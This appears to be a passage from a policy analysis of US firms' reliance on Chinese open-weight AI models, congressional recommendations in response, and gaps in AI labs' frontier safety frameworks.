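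The investigators looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the Cursor coding tool. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's figure that 60% of American requests through the service OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, a downstream developer, turned open weights into a commercial agent by building Cursor's own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It has since told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

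*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the 12 recommendations. Under these, the government would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, evaluate those models systematically, and introduce an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. That list could also help with safety, because a developer would know which products to fix if someone found a dangerous flaw in a base model.

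These measures are reasonable if the worry is dependence or hidden flaws. They do little about misuse because, as Amodei argued in July, criminals can use a model without a federal contract. Uren finds the report vague on the security risks to companies that use Chinese models and points out that DoorDash already treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

The chairmen cite public reports that an intruder used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. This is closer to direct evidence of harm from open models than the general rise in attacks. But DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so the attacker may not have needed the weights.

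The report also covers training data, which is unusual for a policy document. It finds that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies American data-labelling companies as the concern. If paid datasets worry Congress, free ones should matter too, because Chinese labs can download NVIDIA's and Microsoft's agent data as easily as anyone else.

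The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. That access would probably include authorised distillation. The programme could give American companies a good alternative to Chinese models, but it would put more of the frontier models' capabilities into weights that anyone can download, including the Chinese labs. Its models would need the same tests before release as any other open model.

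### The labs' own safety frameworks

Where the law leaves the decision to the developer, the developer's safety framework matters most, and in some cases it is legally binding. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that California can too.

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and they measure written commitments, not what companies do. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more without inventing anything.

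Several companies have written marginal risk into their policies by measuring risk relative to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Meta published no assessment of its Llama 4 models against its own framework when it released them with open weights in 2025.

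Under Meta's framework at the time, the company would keep a model it rated "high" risk internal but could release one it rated "moderate", such as Code World Model. The ratings covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but there was no threshold for a model that speeds up AI research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all set such thresholds, but designed them mainly for hosted models and internal use. These thresholds are difficult to apply to open weights, which much richer developers can retrain.

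Autonomy has received less attention than weapons. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI put long-range autonomy in a category for further research, without the firm thresholds it set for biology and cybersecurity. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against loss of control were mostly descriptions of open research problems. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote specifically for open weights leaves out loss of control.

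No major lab appears to have a threshold for publishing trajectories or environments. The frameworks cover what a lab's own models can do, so a lab can release a large set of agent data without triggering a review, even if the data would make other people's models much more capable. Labs have little legal reason to change this, because a large developer could be fined for breaking a rule about datasets only if it had written that rule into its framework.
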